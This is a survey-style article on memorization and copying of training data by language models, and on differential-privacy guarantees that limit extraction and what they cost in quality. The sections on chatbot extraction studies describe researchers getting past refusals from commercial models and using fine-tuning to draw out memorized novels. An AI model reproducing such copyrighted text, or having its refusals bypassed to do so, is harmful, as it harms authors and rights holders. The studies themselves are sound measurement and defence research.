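# Formal guarantees against training data copying and the utility they cost

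## Memorization, copying and how both are measured

Generative AI models are trained on large collections of existing work to produce text, images or other media. Most of their output is new, but occasionally a language model outputs a page of a novel from its training data almost word for word, or an image model outputs a photograph it was trained on. Authors, publishers and artists have objected both to this copying and to the training itself. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) counts more than one hundred pending lawsuits alleging that generative AI infringes copyright.

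Developers have mostly responded with practical measures, such as filters that block recognized passages and extra training that makes a model refuse requests for them. These often work, but nobody can say in advance how often they will fail. A smaller body of research tries to prove a limit on the probability of a copy before anyone uses the model. Some proposals change how the model trains and others change how it picks its next word, and they reduce quality by different amounts. The proposals share a vocabulary drawn from computer science and copyright law.

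### Memorization, regurgitation and extraction

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A decoding rule picks one, the program appends it, and the cycle repeats. Multiplying the probabilities of each token in a passage gives the probability that the model produces the whole passage. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers used to compute these probabilities, so that text resembling the training data becomes likely. It also makes the exact wording of some training passages likely.

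Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, distinguish memorization, regurgitation and extraction. A model has *memorized* a piece of training data if someone could reconstruct an exact or near-exact copy of it from the model by any means. *Regurgitation* happens when the model outputs such a copy, whether or not the user wanted one. *Extraction* happens when a user sets out to get such a copy from the model and succeeds.

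Memorization is therefore a fact about the weights, while regurgitation and extraction are facts about outputs. A memorized passage may never surface, because no prompt that anyone tries brings it out. Some formal guarantees limit what training can store in the weights; others leave the weights alone and limit only what comes out. (Whether weights that hold a memorized work are themselves a copy in law is a separate question, on which a German and an English court have disagreed.)

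Two generated images show what Cooper and Grimmelmann count as memorization. Given the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", the image model Stable Diffusion produced a slightly grainy version of a photograph of her from its training set, which is memorization. Another image model, DALL·E 3, produced a picture of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in Telford. This is not memorization in the technical sense, because no such picture existed beforehand, but it still plainly shows Darth Vader, and a film studio might object to it.

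### What the law counts as a copy

To win a copyright case in the United States, the owner of a work has to show, roughly, that the defendant had access to the work and that the defendant's work is substantially similar to it. Access matters because two people who write the same sentence independently do not infringe each other's rights. For a generative model, access usually depends on whether the work was in the training data. *CopyBench* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2024) describes substantial similarity as the reproduction of a substantial amount of the author's original expression. Even if the owner shows both, the defendant may escape liability under the doctrine of fair use.

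Copyright protects expression but not facts or ideas, so a model may repeat every date in a history book as long as it does not repeat the historian's sentences. The line is harder to draw in fiction. A US court held in 1930 that protection cannot stop at the literal text, "else a plagiarist would escape by immaterial variations", and later courts have found that copying plots and characters can infringe as well. Copyright does not protect a stock figure such as the gruff detective, but it may protect a character with specific traits, habits and history. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) builds an automatic evaluator around that distinction.

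Computer scientists distinguish three kinds of copy. A *verbatim* copy matches the original token for token. A *near-verbatim* copy is within a small, fixed number of edits of the original, usually counted as Levenshtein distance, which is the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other. A *non-literal* copy uses different words but retells the same events or reuses the same characters.

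Even including near-verbatim copies complicates the mathematics. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* that a passage of 50 tokens, in a vocabulary of 32,000, has more than a trillion variants that differ from it in at most two positions. A bound on the probability of one exact string barely limits the total probability of its variants. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Meta's Llama 2 70B had less than one chance in a thousand of producing the exact text, but a combined probability of 0.777 of producing a near-verbatim version that a reader would still call a copy, such as one with an extra space after a dash.

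### Surprisal, and the distance between two models

The surprisal of a text is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gives it. It is measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A token with probability one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a token with probability one eighth has a surprisal of 3 bits. The surprisal of a passage is the sum of its tokens' surprisals, because the tokens' probabilities multiply.

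Suppose a model trained without a certain novel gives a 100-token passage from it an average surprisal of 3 bits per token. The passage then has a total surprisal of 300 bits, which means the model gives it a probability of 2⁻³⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻⁹¹. If another model reproduces the passage faithfully without having it in the prompt, that is strong evidence that the model had access to the text, because a chance match is too unlikely to be a plausible explanation.

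Some real text is far more predictable than 3 bits per token. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested this on novels published after the models had finished training. At successive points in each book, they gave the model the preceding text and computed the probability of the next 50 tokens. In one novel with about 62,000 such continuations, the most likely one had a probability of around 10⁻¹⁶, excluding the copyright notice and popular quotations. That is about 53 bits over 50 tokens, or roughly one bit per token. Even at one bit per token, the probability of reproducing a 100-token passage by chance would be about 10⁻³⁰.

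Extraction is weaker evidence of memorization when the passage is short. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue that a claim of memorization requires running the same test on similar text that the model cannot have trained on. They made this comparison using Wikipedia text and OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public. When the target was only 10 tokens long, the model correctly completed 7.5% of training passages, but it completed unseen passages about a quarter as often. Roughly 24% of the apparent extractions were thus false positives, in which the model had simply guessed the next few words. The comparison also prevents repetition from being mistaken for memorization, because a capable model asked to repeat a text in its prompt does so equally well whether or not it trained on that text.

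For 50-token passages from books, the same comparison gave a threshold for Llama 3.1 70B of between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, depending on the book. A training passage with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, for example, is too likely for guesswork to explain, so the model has memorized it to some degree, but nobody could draw enough samples to see the model produce it. Cooper, Swanberg and their co-authors would therefore reserve the term "extractable" for memorized text that a realistic number of queries is nearly certain to produce.

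Most of the guarantees compare two models instead of testing one. The yardstick is a *safe model*, meaning a model trained without access to the work in question, and the comparison uses one of two distances. Write p(y) for the probability that the model in use gives an output y, and q(y) for the probability that the safe model gives it. The log-ratio log₂(p(y)/q(y)) measures in bits how much likelier the output has become. *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average of this log-ratio over the outputs of the model in use:

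KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) · log₂(p(y)/q(y))

*Max divergence* is the largest log-ratio for any single output. The two measures can differ enormously. Suppose a model trained on the novel produces the 300-bit passage once in every hundred responses to some prompt, and that both models divide the rest of their probability among other outputs in the same proportions.

| Output | Safe model (q) | Model in use (p) | Log-ratio, in bits |
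|---|---|---|---|
| The 100-token passage | 2⁻³⁰⁰ | 0.01 | 293.4 |
| Everything else | almost 1 | 0.99 | −0.0145 |

The max divergence is 293.4 bits. The KL divergence is 0.01 × 293.4 − 0.99 × 0.0145, or about 2.9 bits. Because KL divergence is an average, it stays small even though one response in a hundred is a copy, and a 3-bit cap on it would permit this. A 20-bit cap on max divergence would rule it out, because no output could gain more than 20 bits and the passage would have a probability of at most 2⁻²⁸⁰.

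### How much text comes out of models

The best evidence on individual books comes from open-weight models, because researchers can read their probabilities directly. In a 2025 study, Cooper, Lemley and their co-authors tested 14 such models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers had used for training. They counted a 50-token passage as extracted if the model, given the preceding 50 tokens, had at least a 0.1% chance of producing it exactly. A passage at that threshold has a surprisal of about 10 bits across all 50 tokens, far lower than any unseen prose in their tests.

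Most models had memorized little of most books, but there were large exceptions. Llama 3.1 70B would complete passages covering 91% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* at least once in a hundred tries, and passages covering 43% at least half the time. The researchers got the model to generate a nearly perfect copy of the whole book from its opening words alone. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta, the share at the one-in-a-hundred level was 0.38%. The same model's average extraction rate across random passages from Books3 was about 0.6%, so a low average doesn't rule out extensive memorization of a particular book. Memorization also depends on the model. Pythia 12B was also trained on Books3, but yielded only 0.4% of *Harry Potter* at the one-in-a-hundred level.

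These figures depend on how much context the prompt gives. Llama 3.1 70B yielded about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50 tokens of context and nearly 80% with 800. The figures also depend on how closely a passage must match to count as a copy. On Wikipedia articles from its training data, OLMo 2 32B had an extraction rate of 1.42% for verbatim copies and 2.57% for copies within five edits, according to the near-verbatim study by Cooper and colleagues. Their method gives only a lower bound on the true rate. In the Llama 2 family, exact matching missed more copies as model size grew. Allowing five edits added 76 passages of *The Great Gatsby* for the smallest model and 1,606 for the largest.

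Commercial chatbots are harder to test because their makers hide the models' probabilities and add safeguards. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports tests run in August and September 2025. The researchers supplied a short opening from a book and repeatedly asked for the continuation, counting only near-verbatim blocks of at least 100 words. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, they recovered 95.8% of the book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to get around initial refusals from Claude and GPT-4.1, but not from Gemini or Grok. The Claude run cost about $120 and the Gemini run under $3.

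Those four numbers can't be used to rank the models, since the settings differed from model to model, and they aren't typical, since most of the other runs recovered 10% of a book or less. They also come from products of 2025, not the systems on sale at the end of 2026. But a low percentage can still be a lot of text. The 4.0% from GPT-4.1, for example, came to about 3,200 words. As expected, the runs recovered nothing from a novel published after all four models had finished training.

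Refusals seem to hide memorized text without removing it. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three commercial-scale models (trained them a little further) to expand plot summaries into prose. They then gave the models summaries of other books, which contained at most an occasional phrase from the original text. For some books, the outputs reproduced 85–90% of the words, and the longest unbroken match exceeded 460 words. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone led the models to reproduce text by more than 30 other authors. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories led them to reproduce very little, which suggests that fine-tuning exposed text already stored in the weights.

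The headline percentage needs careful reading, however, because it counts every match of five words or more, pooled over 100 attempts per excerpt. In the tests across authors, 77% of the covered words were in matches of only five to nine words. Liu and colleagues ran controls that put the level of chance well below their results, but their percentages are not comparable with those of Ahmed and colleagues. The longer matches are more persuasive evidence. For GPT-4o, matches of more than 50 words covered 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*.

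Most chatbot users are not trying to extract training data. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave models of that year ordinary writing tasks and searched for the output in ten terabytes of web text. Between 7% and 15% of the output was in strings of at least 50 characters that already existed online. Human writing on comparable tasks mostly had less overlap, with a median of zero. Many strings of that length are stock phrases, so this is weak evidence of copying in any legal sense. Long matches were rare, with about 2.5% of responses containing a 100-character match and about 0.01% containing a 1,000-character match, though 0.01% would still be many responses on a service with many millions of users.

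Researchers have studied non-literal copying much less. To measure it, Chen and colleagues asked models for an original story that began from an event in a well-known novel, then counted how many of the novel's other events and characters appeared. Between the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3, the share of stories that reused too many characters rose from 4.5% to 15.6%, and the share that reused too many events more than doubled. In a separate test, literal copying rose from 0.2% to 10.5%. A decoding rule that blocks word-for-word overlap with protected text reduced literal copying but did not change non-literal copying. A proof about strings of tokens may well have the same limitation.

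### What a guarantee has to specify

The claim that a model "copies with probability below one in a million" is incomplete without a definition of a copy. If only the exact string counts, a model that outputs the *Gatsby* passage with the extra space can still satisfy the claim. If near-verbatim versions also count, the claim has to bound their total probability, and it still leaves out plots and characters.

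A guarantee also has to specify which users it covers. One that holds for people who want a cover letter may fail for someone who pastes in half a chapter and asks for the rest. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o produced no match longer than 26 words before fine-tuning, but reproduced most of *Coraline* afterwards.

The number of queries matters because small probabilities add up. A passage with a 0.1% chance per attempt has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 attempts. If a million users each sent the right prompt once, they would receive about 1,000 copies in total. A bound on a single response therefore needs a rule for how the risk accumulates over many responses.

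Finally, the guarantee needs a baseline, since some text is easy to guess without access to the model. Someone with 100 guesses at a random four-digit code succeeds 1% of the time, whereas someone with a billion guesses at a 300-bit passage has almost no chance. Differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one training item barely changes the probability of any result. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) proves that the protection this gives against extraction unavoidably depends on how guessable the secret was beforehand. Differential privacy limits extraction for every secret only up to a threshold of guessability, which depends on the strength of the privacy guarantee.

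## How differentially private training limits extraction

Differential privacy began as a way to answer questions about confidential databases. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an analyst who asks a hospital for its patients' average length of stay. The answer should be nearly the same whether or not any one patient is in the records. The same idea applies to a language model, with the training text as the records and the full set of weights as the answer.

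Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one item. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The set S can contain any possible training results, including all the weights from which a particular attack recovers a particular paragraph, so a definition written for databases can also limit copying. When δ = 0, the guarantee is called pure DP. If ε is also 0, the result cannot depend on the data, so the model learns nothing. At ε = 1, one item can make a result up to about 2.7 times as likely, and at ε = 8, up to about 3,000 times as likely. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, analysts usually keep ε below 1 for simple statistics but accept values up to about 10 in deep learning.

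### Clipping, noise and accounting

Ordinary training repeatedly takes a batch of examples, computes each example's gradient (the direction to move the weights to make that example more likely), and moves the weights along the average gradient. Nothing limits the size of a gradient, so one odd passage can shift the weights a long way.

Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, gave the private version its standard form, known as DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent). Each step goes as follows:

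1. Put each training example into the batch independently, with a small probability q.
2. Compute a separate gradient for every example in the batch.
3. If a gradient is longer than a fixed limit C, shrink it to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate.
5. Divide by the expected batch size and move the weights.

Each example must be clipped separately so that adding or removing one changes the sum by at most C, and the noise is scaled to that maximum. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with a billion parameters that Google trained from scratch in this way, with about 518,000 text sequences per batch and σ of about 0.61. One sequence could contribute at most C to a step, compared with noise of about 0.61C in any direction, while a pattern common to the whole batch could contribute up to 518,000C. The model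 can therefore learn grammar and common facts with little interference from the noise. An attacker who saw a single step might still notice a contribution of size C, but would not know which of the 100,000 steps, if any, had included the sequence.

The last task is to add up the privacy loss over the run. The simplest rule sums the ε and δ of all the steps, but the total is too large to be useful. A tighter total is possible because each example is absent from most batches, which cuts the loss per step roughly in proportion to q. The losses also partly cancel, so the total grows with the square root of the number of steps T. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) gives the rough formula ε ≈ q·√(T·ln(1/δ))/σ, though developers normally use software that computes a tighter figure. For a run with q = 0.01, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps, Abadi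 and colleagues got ε ≈ 9.34 from the best earlier theorem and 1.26 from their own accounting method.

These calculations assume that the batches are random samples. Many developers instead shuffle the data and pass through it in order, and Ponomareva and colleagues report that quoting the stronger bound anyway is common but inaccurate. The *VaultGemma* team built random sampling into its data loader. Clipping and noise also make the model worse, as the next section discusses.

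### Why later use cannot weaken the guarantee

DP-SGD's privacy guarantee applies to the model's weights, so it also applies to anything computed from them. Suppose a user applies some procedure g to the model, such as sending it a million prompts or fine-tuning it on other text. The event "g outputs the paragraph" is the same as the event "training produced weights from which g outputs the paragraph", and the definition of differential privacy already covers every such event. This property, called post-processing, holds even if the developer publishes the weights.

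No amount of fine-tuning can push extraction from a model trained under DP above the bound, provided that the fine-tuning data do not contain the protected passage. This matters because Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuning was enough to extract memorized novels from the commercial models they tested. The guarantee covers only the data used in the private stage, so if a developer trains on the web without DP and then fine-tunes with it, the web text has no protection.

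### From a privacy guarantee to a bound on extraction

Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, considered an attacker who knows the training algorithm, the finished weights and all of the training data except one item. A bound that holds against this attacker also holds against real attackers, who know less. The attacker starts with a probability for each candidate for the missing item. Let κ be the chance that the attacker's best guess is right without access to the model.

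The bound takes only a few lines to derive. For each candidate passage z, let S_z be the set of weights from which the attack outputs z. Under pure DP,

P[M(D with z) ∈ S_z] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D without z) ∈ S_z]

Averaging both sides over the candidates, weighted by the attacker's probabilities, gives the attack's success rate on the left and e^ε times the success rate of the same attack on a model that never saw the passage on the right. That model contains no information about which candidate is the true one, so the attack can only guess, and a guess succeeds with probability at most κ. Extraction therefore succeeds with probability at most e^ε·κ.

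How useful this bound is depends almost entirely on κ, the probability that the attacker could guess the data without the model. Hayes and colleagues use the example of a photograph of a car with four unknown digits on its number plate, so κ is 1 in 10,000. The bound is about 0.5% at ε = 4 and about 30% at ε = 8. At ε = 10 it exceeds 1 and provides no guarantee. But for a passage that the attacker could guess only with probability 2⁻³⁰⁰, the bound at ε = 8 is about 2⁻²⁸⁸, which is still negligible.

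DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise, which cannot provide pure DP, so Balle and colleagues also proved a version of their result for a relaxed definition that DP-SGD satisfies. In their experiments, they trained a neural network to reconstruct a training image from a classifier's weights. It succeeded against ordinary classifiers of handwritten digits but failed against privately trained ones, even at large ε, where the classifiers lost almost no accuracy.

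One failed attack doesn't show that a better attack would fail too. Hayes and colleagues removed much of this uncertainty for small image classifiers by deriving a tighter bound on attack success directly from the noise in DP-SGD, then building an attack that nearly reached it. Their attacker sees every noisy gradient and has to pick the true image out of ten. They also found that ε and δ alone don't determine the risk. With ε fixed at 4 and δ at 10⁻⁵, raising the sampling rate q from 0.01 to 0.99 raised the bound from about 0.20 to 0.35 and the attack's success from about 0.15 to 0.32.

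A fuller description of the guarantee avoids this problem. Suppose a test inspects a model and decides whether a certain passage was in its training data. If the test wrongly answers "yes" with probability at most α, then f(α) is the smallest probability with which it can wrongly answer "no". A procedure with no privacy can have f(α) = 0, and one with perfect privacy has f(α) = 1 − α. The trade-off function f describes the full relationship between false alarms and misses, which ε and δ describe only roughly. *Bounding data reconstruction attacks with the hypothesis testing interpretation of differential privacy* (2023) uses the trade-off function because the bound of Hayes and colleagues needed a random simulation that was exact only in the limit and impractical for large datasets.

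Any extraction attack can serve as such a test: run the attack, and answer "yes" if it outputs the passage. On a model that never saw the passage, this gives a false alarm with probability at most κ on average. On a model that did see it, the test is right exactly when extraction succeeds, so extraction succeeds with probability at most 1 − f(κ). Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, showed that this one expression covers all three kinds of attack in their title. Under (ε, δ)-DP it becomes

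1 − f(κ) = min{1, δ + e^ε·κ, 1 − e^(−ε)·(1 − δ − κ)}

The last term matters only for secrets that are easy to guess. For a coin flip under pure DP at ε = 1, the middle term is 1.36, which sets no limit because a probability can't exceed 1, while the last term is 0.82.

Using the real f instead of the outline can considerably lower the bound on an attacker's success. The US Census Bureau released its 2020 state-level data with ε = 10.6. Under a standard analysis of that figure, an attacker could gain more than 99 percentage points over guessing in the worst case. Kulynych and colleagues lower this bound to 52 points, and to far less for an attacker trying to learn whether someone has a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

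Che and colleagues extended the result to language models in 2026. Their attacker may send any number of prompts, choose each one based on earlier answers, and use any decoding rule, but must finally output a list of at most m candidates. The baseline κ becomes the combined probability of the m best guesses, given everything the attacker knows, including the rest of the training data. The bound is still 1 − f(κ).

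They also proved that nobody can improve this bound using the DP guarantee alone. Their proof constructs a procedure that publishes m of the N candidates, including the true secret with a carefully chosen probability. This procedure satisfies the privacy guarantee, and an attacker who copies out the published list succeeds with probability exactly 1 − f(m/N). The procedure is nothing like a language model, and real models may leak much less, but proving that would require specific facts about how language models train.

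### How unpredictable a passage has to be

Che and colleagues turn the bound into a rule that a developer could check. The min-entropy H of a secret is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability of its likeliest candidate. The best m guesses then succeed with probability at most m·2^(−H), and pure DP multiplies this by at most e^ε. To keep the risk below some level τ, it is enough that e^ε·m·2^(−H) ≤ τ. Taking logarithms gives

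H ≥ ε·log₂(e) + log₂(m/τ)

The first term converts ε from nats into bits. For ε = 8, a list of 1,000 guesses and a risk of one in a million, the rule requires 11.5 + 29.9 bits, or about 41. At 3 bits per token, that is about 14 tokens.

| ε | Most that one item can multiply a probability by | Bits required (m = 1,000, τ = 10⁻⁶) | Tokens at 3 bits each | Tokens at 1 bit each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
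| 1 | 2.7 | 31.3 | 11 | 32 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 32.8 | 11 | 33 |
| 8 | about 3,000 | 41.4 | 14 | 42 |
| 40 | about 2 × 10¹⁷ | 87.6 | 30 | 88 |

The last column is the cautious one, based on the most predictable continuation in the tests on unseen novels by Cooper and colleagues.

Differentially private training with ε = 8 can make it practically impossible to extract a long passage that occurs once in the training data, even though privacy researchers usually consider ε = 8 weak. It allows an attacker to tell whether a given passage was in the training data with up to 99.97% accuracy, so it gives almost no protection to a patient who needs to keep their presence in a dataset secret. But membership is a single bit of information, whereas an attacker extracting a page of prose must recover hundreds or thousands of bits.

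Surprisal is an imperfect measure for the rule because it depends on the actual text, while min-entropy depends on the likeliest alternative. A secret with one very likely candidate is easy to guess on average. Che and colleagues tested this by planting strings in a model's training data. In one test, using surprisal wrongly placed 140 of the 240 strings on the safe side of the threshold.

Surprisal is enough, however, for a narrower claim about a fixed prompt that does not depend on the passage. In that case, the definition of DP applies to the passage directly, with no averaging over candidates. Averaged over training runs, the private model's probability of outputting the passage is at most e^ε times that of a model trained without the passage. The figure of 14 tokens therefore holds unchanged for 1,000 responses to one such prompt.

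In a simulation by Che and colleagues, the attack's success depended heavily on how easy the secret was to guess. They released noisy counts under pure DP with ε = 1 and allowed the attacker four guesses. The attack recovered a secret with 2.5 bits of min-entropy 41% of the time, but four guesses made without seeing the release would have succeeded 35.5% of the time. It recovered a 10-bit secret only 1% of the time.

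A test on a real model also supports the theory. *VaultGemma* prompted its DP-trained model with 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it produced the next 50. The model showed no memorization, even when 10% of the continuation was allowed to differ. Every earlier Gemma model was trained without DP, and all of them showed some memorization. The test used only one kind of prompt, so it is weaker evidence than a determined attack that failed would be.

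### What a non-zero δ adds

With δ above zero, the bound becomes δ + e^ε·κ. As a passage gets longer, the second term shrinks towards zero but δ stays the same, so the bound never falls below δ. A developer who reports δ = 10⁻⁵ therefore cannot use this bound to certify a risk of one in a million for any passage, however long.

In the worst case, δ allows a procedure that behaves perfectly most of the time but publishes each record outright with probability δ. Across n records, an average of δ·n would leak, so the usual advice is to keep δ far below 1/n. *VaultGemma* reports δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ per sequence of 1,024 tokens. Its 13 trillion training tokens would make about 12.7 billion such sequences, so δ·n is about 1.4, well above what that advice allows.

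DP-SGD does not fail in this all-or-nothing way. The same training run satisfies many pairs of ε and δ at once, so a developer can quote a much smaller δ with a larger ε. By the rough formula above, going from δ = 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻²⁰ about doubles ε. If ε rises from 8 to 16, the certificate requires another 11.5 bits, or four more tokens at 3 bits each. For long passages, the much smaller δ is well worth this added requirement, and the figures developers usually publish, chosen with membership inference in mind, understate the protection.

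### A sequence, a book or an author

The guarantee covers one item, called the privacy unit, and the developer decides what counts as one. It could be a sequence of tokens, a document, or everything by one author. *VaultGemma* uses the sequence. Its data pipeline cuts long documents into pieces of 1,024 tokens and packs short ones together, so a unit may contain part of a work or several works. If the pipeline samples a document more than once, each repeated sequence counts as a separate unit, so repeated text gets weaker protection.

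A guarantee for small units implies a weaker one for large units. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, if a large unit contains k small ones, ε becomes k·ε and δ becomes k·e^(kε)·δ. In their example, a user contributes up to 20 training examples, and the guarantee for each has ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴. The guarantee for the user then has ε = 40 and δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶.

A novel of 100,000 tokens fills about 98 of *VaultGemma*'s sequences, so the guarantee of ε = 2 per sequence becomes ε = 196 for the whole book. The converted δ is a worse problem because it exceeds 1 at only eleven sequences, and the guarantee then provides no protection. The tighter conversion that Che and colleagues use raises that threshold to thirteen. A new analysis of the training run might give a stronger guarantee for whole books, but *VaultGemma* reports one only for single sequences.

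This gap matters less for word-for-word copying than it seems to. If a paragraph occurs in only one sequence, the per-sequence bound applies to it whether it comes from a short article or a long novel, and nobody can extract the whole novel verbatim without extracting that paragraph. However, κ assumes an attacker who has read all the other training data, including the rest of the book. Even this attacker would rarely guess a long paragraph word for word, but would already know the characters, the plot and any recurring phrases. A per-sequence guarantee does not stop a model from learning these too.

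A developer can protect whole works by combining the gradients of all the sequences in a work and clipping the total, rather than clipping each sequence's gradient separately. A whole book can then change the weights no more than a single sequence could under per-sequence clipping. Ponomareva and colleagues describe this method for all the data that one user contributes. Applying it to books would require knowing which sequences come from which book, including quotations on other people's web pages.

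Two values of ε may not be comparable even when their units match. Some guarantees compare datasets in which one item is added or removed, while others compare datasets in which one item is replaced. At the same ε, a replacement guarantee is about twice as strong.

### Memorization scores and extractability

Researchers often measure memorization with a score instead of an attack. A typical score compares the average probability that a model gives to a passage's tokens with and without the passage in the training data. Che and colleagues prove that a high score does not always imply a high risk of extraction, nor a low score safety.

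Differential privacy (DP) can tightly limit extraction of a secret even when it barely limits how much one item can raise a score. Under pure DP, one item can raise a score between 0 and 1 by at most tanh(ε/2). At ε = 8 that limit is 0.9993, which hardly restricts the score. At the same ε, an attacker with 1,000 guesses has less than a one-in-a-million chance of extracting a secret with 42 bits of min-entropy.

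A passage can have a high memorization score and still be practically impossible to extract. Suppose that training narrows each of 50 tokens from thousands of possibilities to four equally likely ones. The probability of each correct token rises to 25%, but the probability of the whole passage is 4⁻⁵⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰, which is too low for an attacker ever to see it. Conversely, a score computed only on the passage's own text may show no memorization even though someone can extract the passage by other means.

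In practice, private fine-tuning seems to suppress both. Che and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 410 million parameters on data containing planted strings, with ε from 0.05 to 16. They extracted none of the strings, and no score rose by more than 0.006. Strings that occurred only once scored just 0.007 even without DP, so they are weak evidence of the noise's effect. Strings that occurred eight times are better evidence because they scored 0.55 without DP.

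A low score cannot replace a bound on extraction because it reflects the model's behaviour on only one text in one context. The bound 1 − f(κ) holds for every prompt, every decoding rule and every later modification of the weights that makes no further use of the passage.

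## What differentially private training costs in quality

DP-SGD makes training private by clipping gradients and adding noise, and both steps harm the model. Clipping skews the direction of the weight updates, while noise adds random error to them. Larger batches reduce the effect of the noise but use computing power that could have gone into a bigger model. As a result, Google's VaultGemma performs roughly like a 2019 model trained without differential privacy.

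### How clipping and noise do damage

Suppose nine examples in a batch each pull a weight down with a gradient of length 1, and a tenth pulls it up with a gradient of length 12. Their average pulls the weight up by 0.3. If the clipping limit C is 1, clipping shrinks the tenth gradient to length 1, and the average pulls the weight down by 0.8. More data of the same kind would not help, because every batch would contain the same error.

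Developers could clip less by raising the limit C, but the noise is proportional to C, so they usually keep it low. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, followed earlier advice and used a limit that clipped most gradients. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *TRAP* that clipping most restrains the examples with the largest gradients. These include one-offs that a model has no need to learn, but also examples of difficult patterns that many examples share.

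The noise affects every weight, so its total length grows with the size of the model. VaultGemma has about a billion weights, so noise of 0.61C on each has a total length of about 19,400C. The sum of the 518,000 clipped gradients in a batch could be longer than that if they all pointed the same way. If they pointed in unrelated directions, their sum would be only about 720C long, and nearly all of the update would be noise. Training still makes progress because the noise tends to cancel over many steps, while the gradients that many examples share add up.

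Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026), in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, show why noise does more harm as a network gets wider. When the noise dominates, its strength in a layer grows with the square root of the layer's width, while the strength of the clipped gradient stays about the same. If the developer keeps the overall update at a suitable size, its useful part shrinks in proportion to 1/√width, so a layer four times as wide gets about half as much useful signal from each step. In their tests on a small image classifier, training behaved alike at different widths with clipping alone, but not once they added noise. This suggests that private training is hard to scale up more because of noise than because of clipping.

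### Why private training needs enormous batches

The weights move along the average gradient, so the noise in each step is divided by the batch size B. With C set to 1, the noise depends on the *noise-batch ratio*, σ/B, which for VaultGemma is 0.614/517,989, or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. In ordinary training, up to a certain batch size, one step with a batch of 1,000 makes roughly as much progress as 1,000 steps with single examples. This does not hold in private training, because each step adds its own noise.

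A larger batch does not reduce the noise without limit. It includes each training sequence more often, which uses up more privacy. The rough formula from the previous section was ε ≈ q·√(T·ln(1/δ))/σ, where T is the number of steps and the sampling rate q is B divided by the number of sequences N. Solving for the noise-batch ratio gives

σ/B ≈ √(T·ln(1/δ)) / (ε·N)

B is no longer on the right-hand side. Where the formula applies, σ has to grow in proportion to B to keep ε fixed, so a larger batch doesn't help. It helps only at smaller batch sizes, where the formula fails because reducing σ further would make ε rise sharply. At larger batch sizes, a developer who wants less noise needs more data, fewer steps or a weaker guarantee.

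McKenna and colleagues found the same pattern with exact privacy accounting. Increasing ε, the batch size or the amount of data alone gave diminishing returns, but increasing the batch size together with ε or the amount of data steadily reduced the noise-batch ratio.

### Scaling laws for private language models

A scaling law predicts a model's loss (its average surprisal per token) from the resources used to train it. For ordinary models, the main choice is how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more text, and a common rule is to use about 20 training tokens per parameter. McKenna and colleagues worked out the equivalent for private training. A developer starts with three budgets:

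- **Compute**, estimated as 6·M·B·S·T arithmetic operations, where M is the number of parameters and S is the number of tokens in a sequence.
- **Privacy**, meaning ε at a fixed δ of 10⁻⁸.
- **Data**, meaning the number N of people who each contribute one sequence.

Fitting a law to all of these at once would have taken a huge number of training runs, so the researchers assumed that privacy, data and batch size affect the loss almost entirely through the noise-batch ratio. That left a function of three inputs, L(M, T, σ/B). To estimate it, they trained BERT models, which learn to fill in missing words, at sizes from 4.5 million to 778 million parameters. They used 18 levels of noise and also trained without noise.

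The fitted relation is mainly a smoothed table of measurements rather than a simple equation. The loss falls with more steps and rises with more noise. The researchers interpolated between measured points and extended each curve to longer runs with L = E + A/T^α, where L is the loss, T is the number of steps, and E, A and α are constants fitted separately for each model size and noise level. To plan a training run, a developer lists every combination of model size, batch size and steps that the compute budget allows, calculates the noise each one needs for the chosen ε, and picks the combination with the lowest predicted loss.

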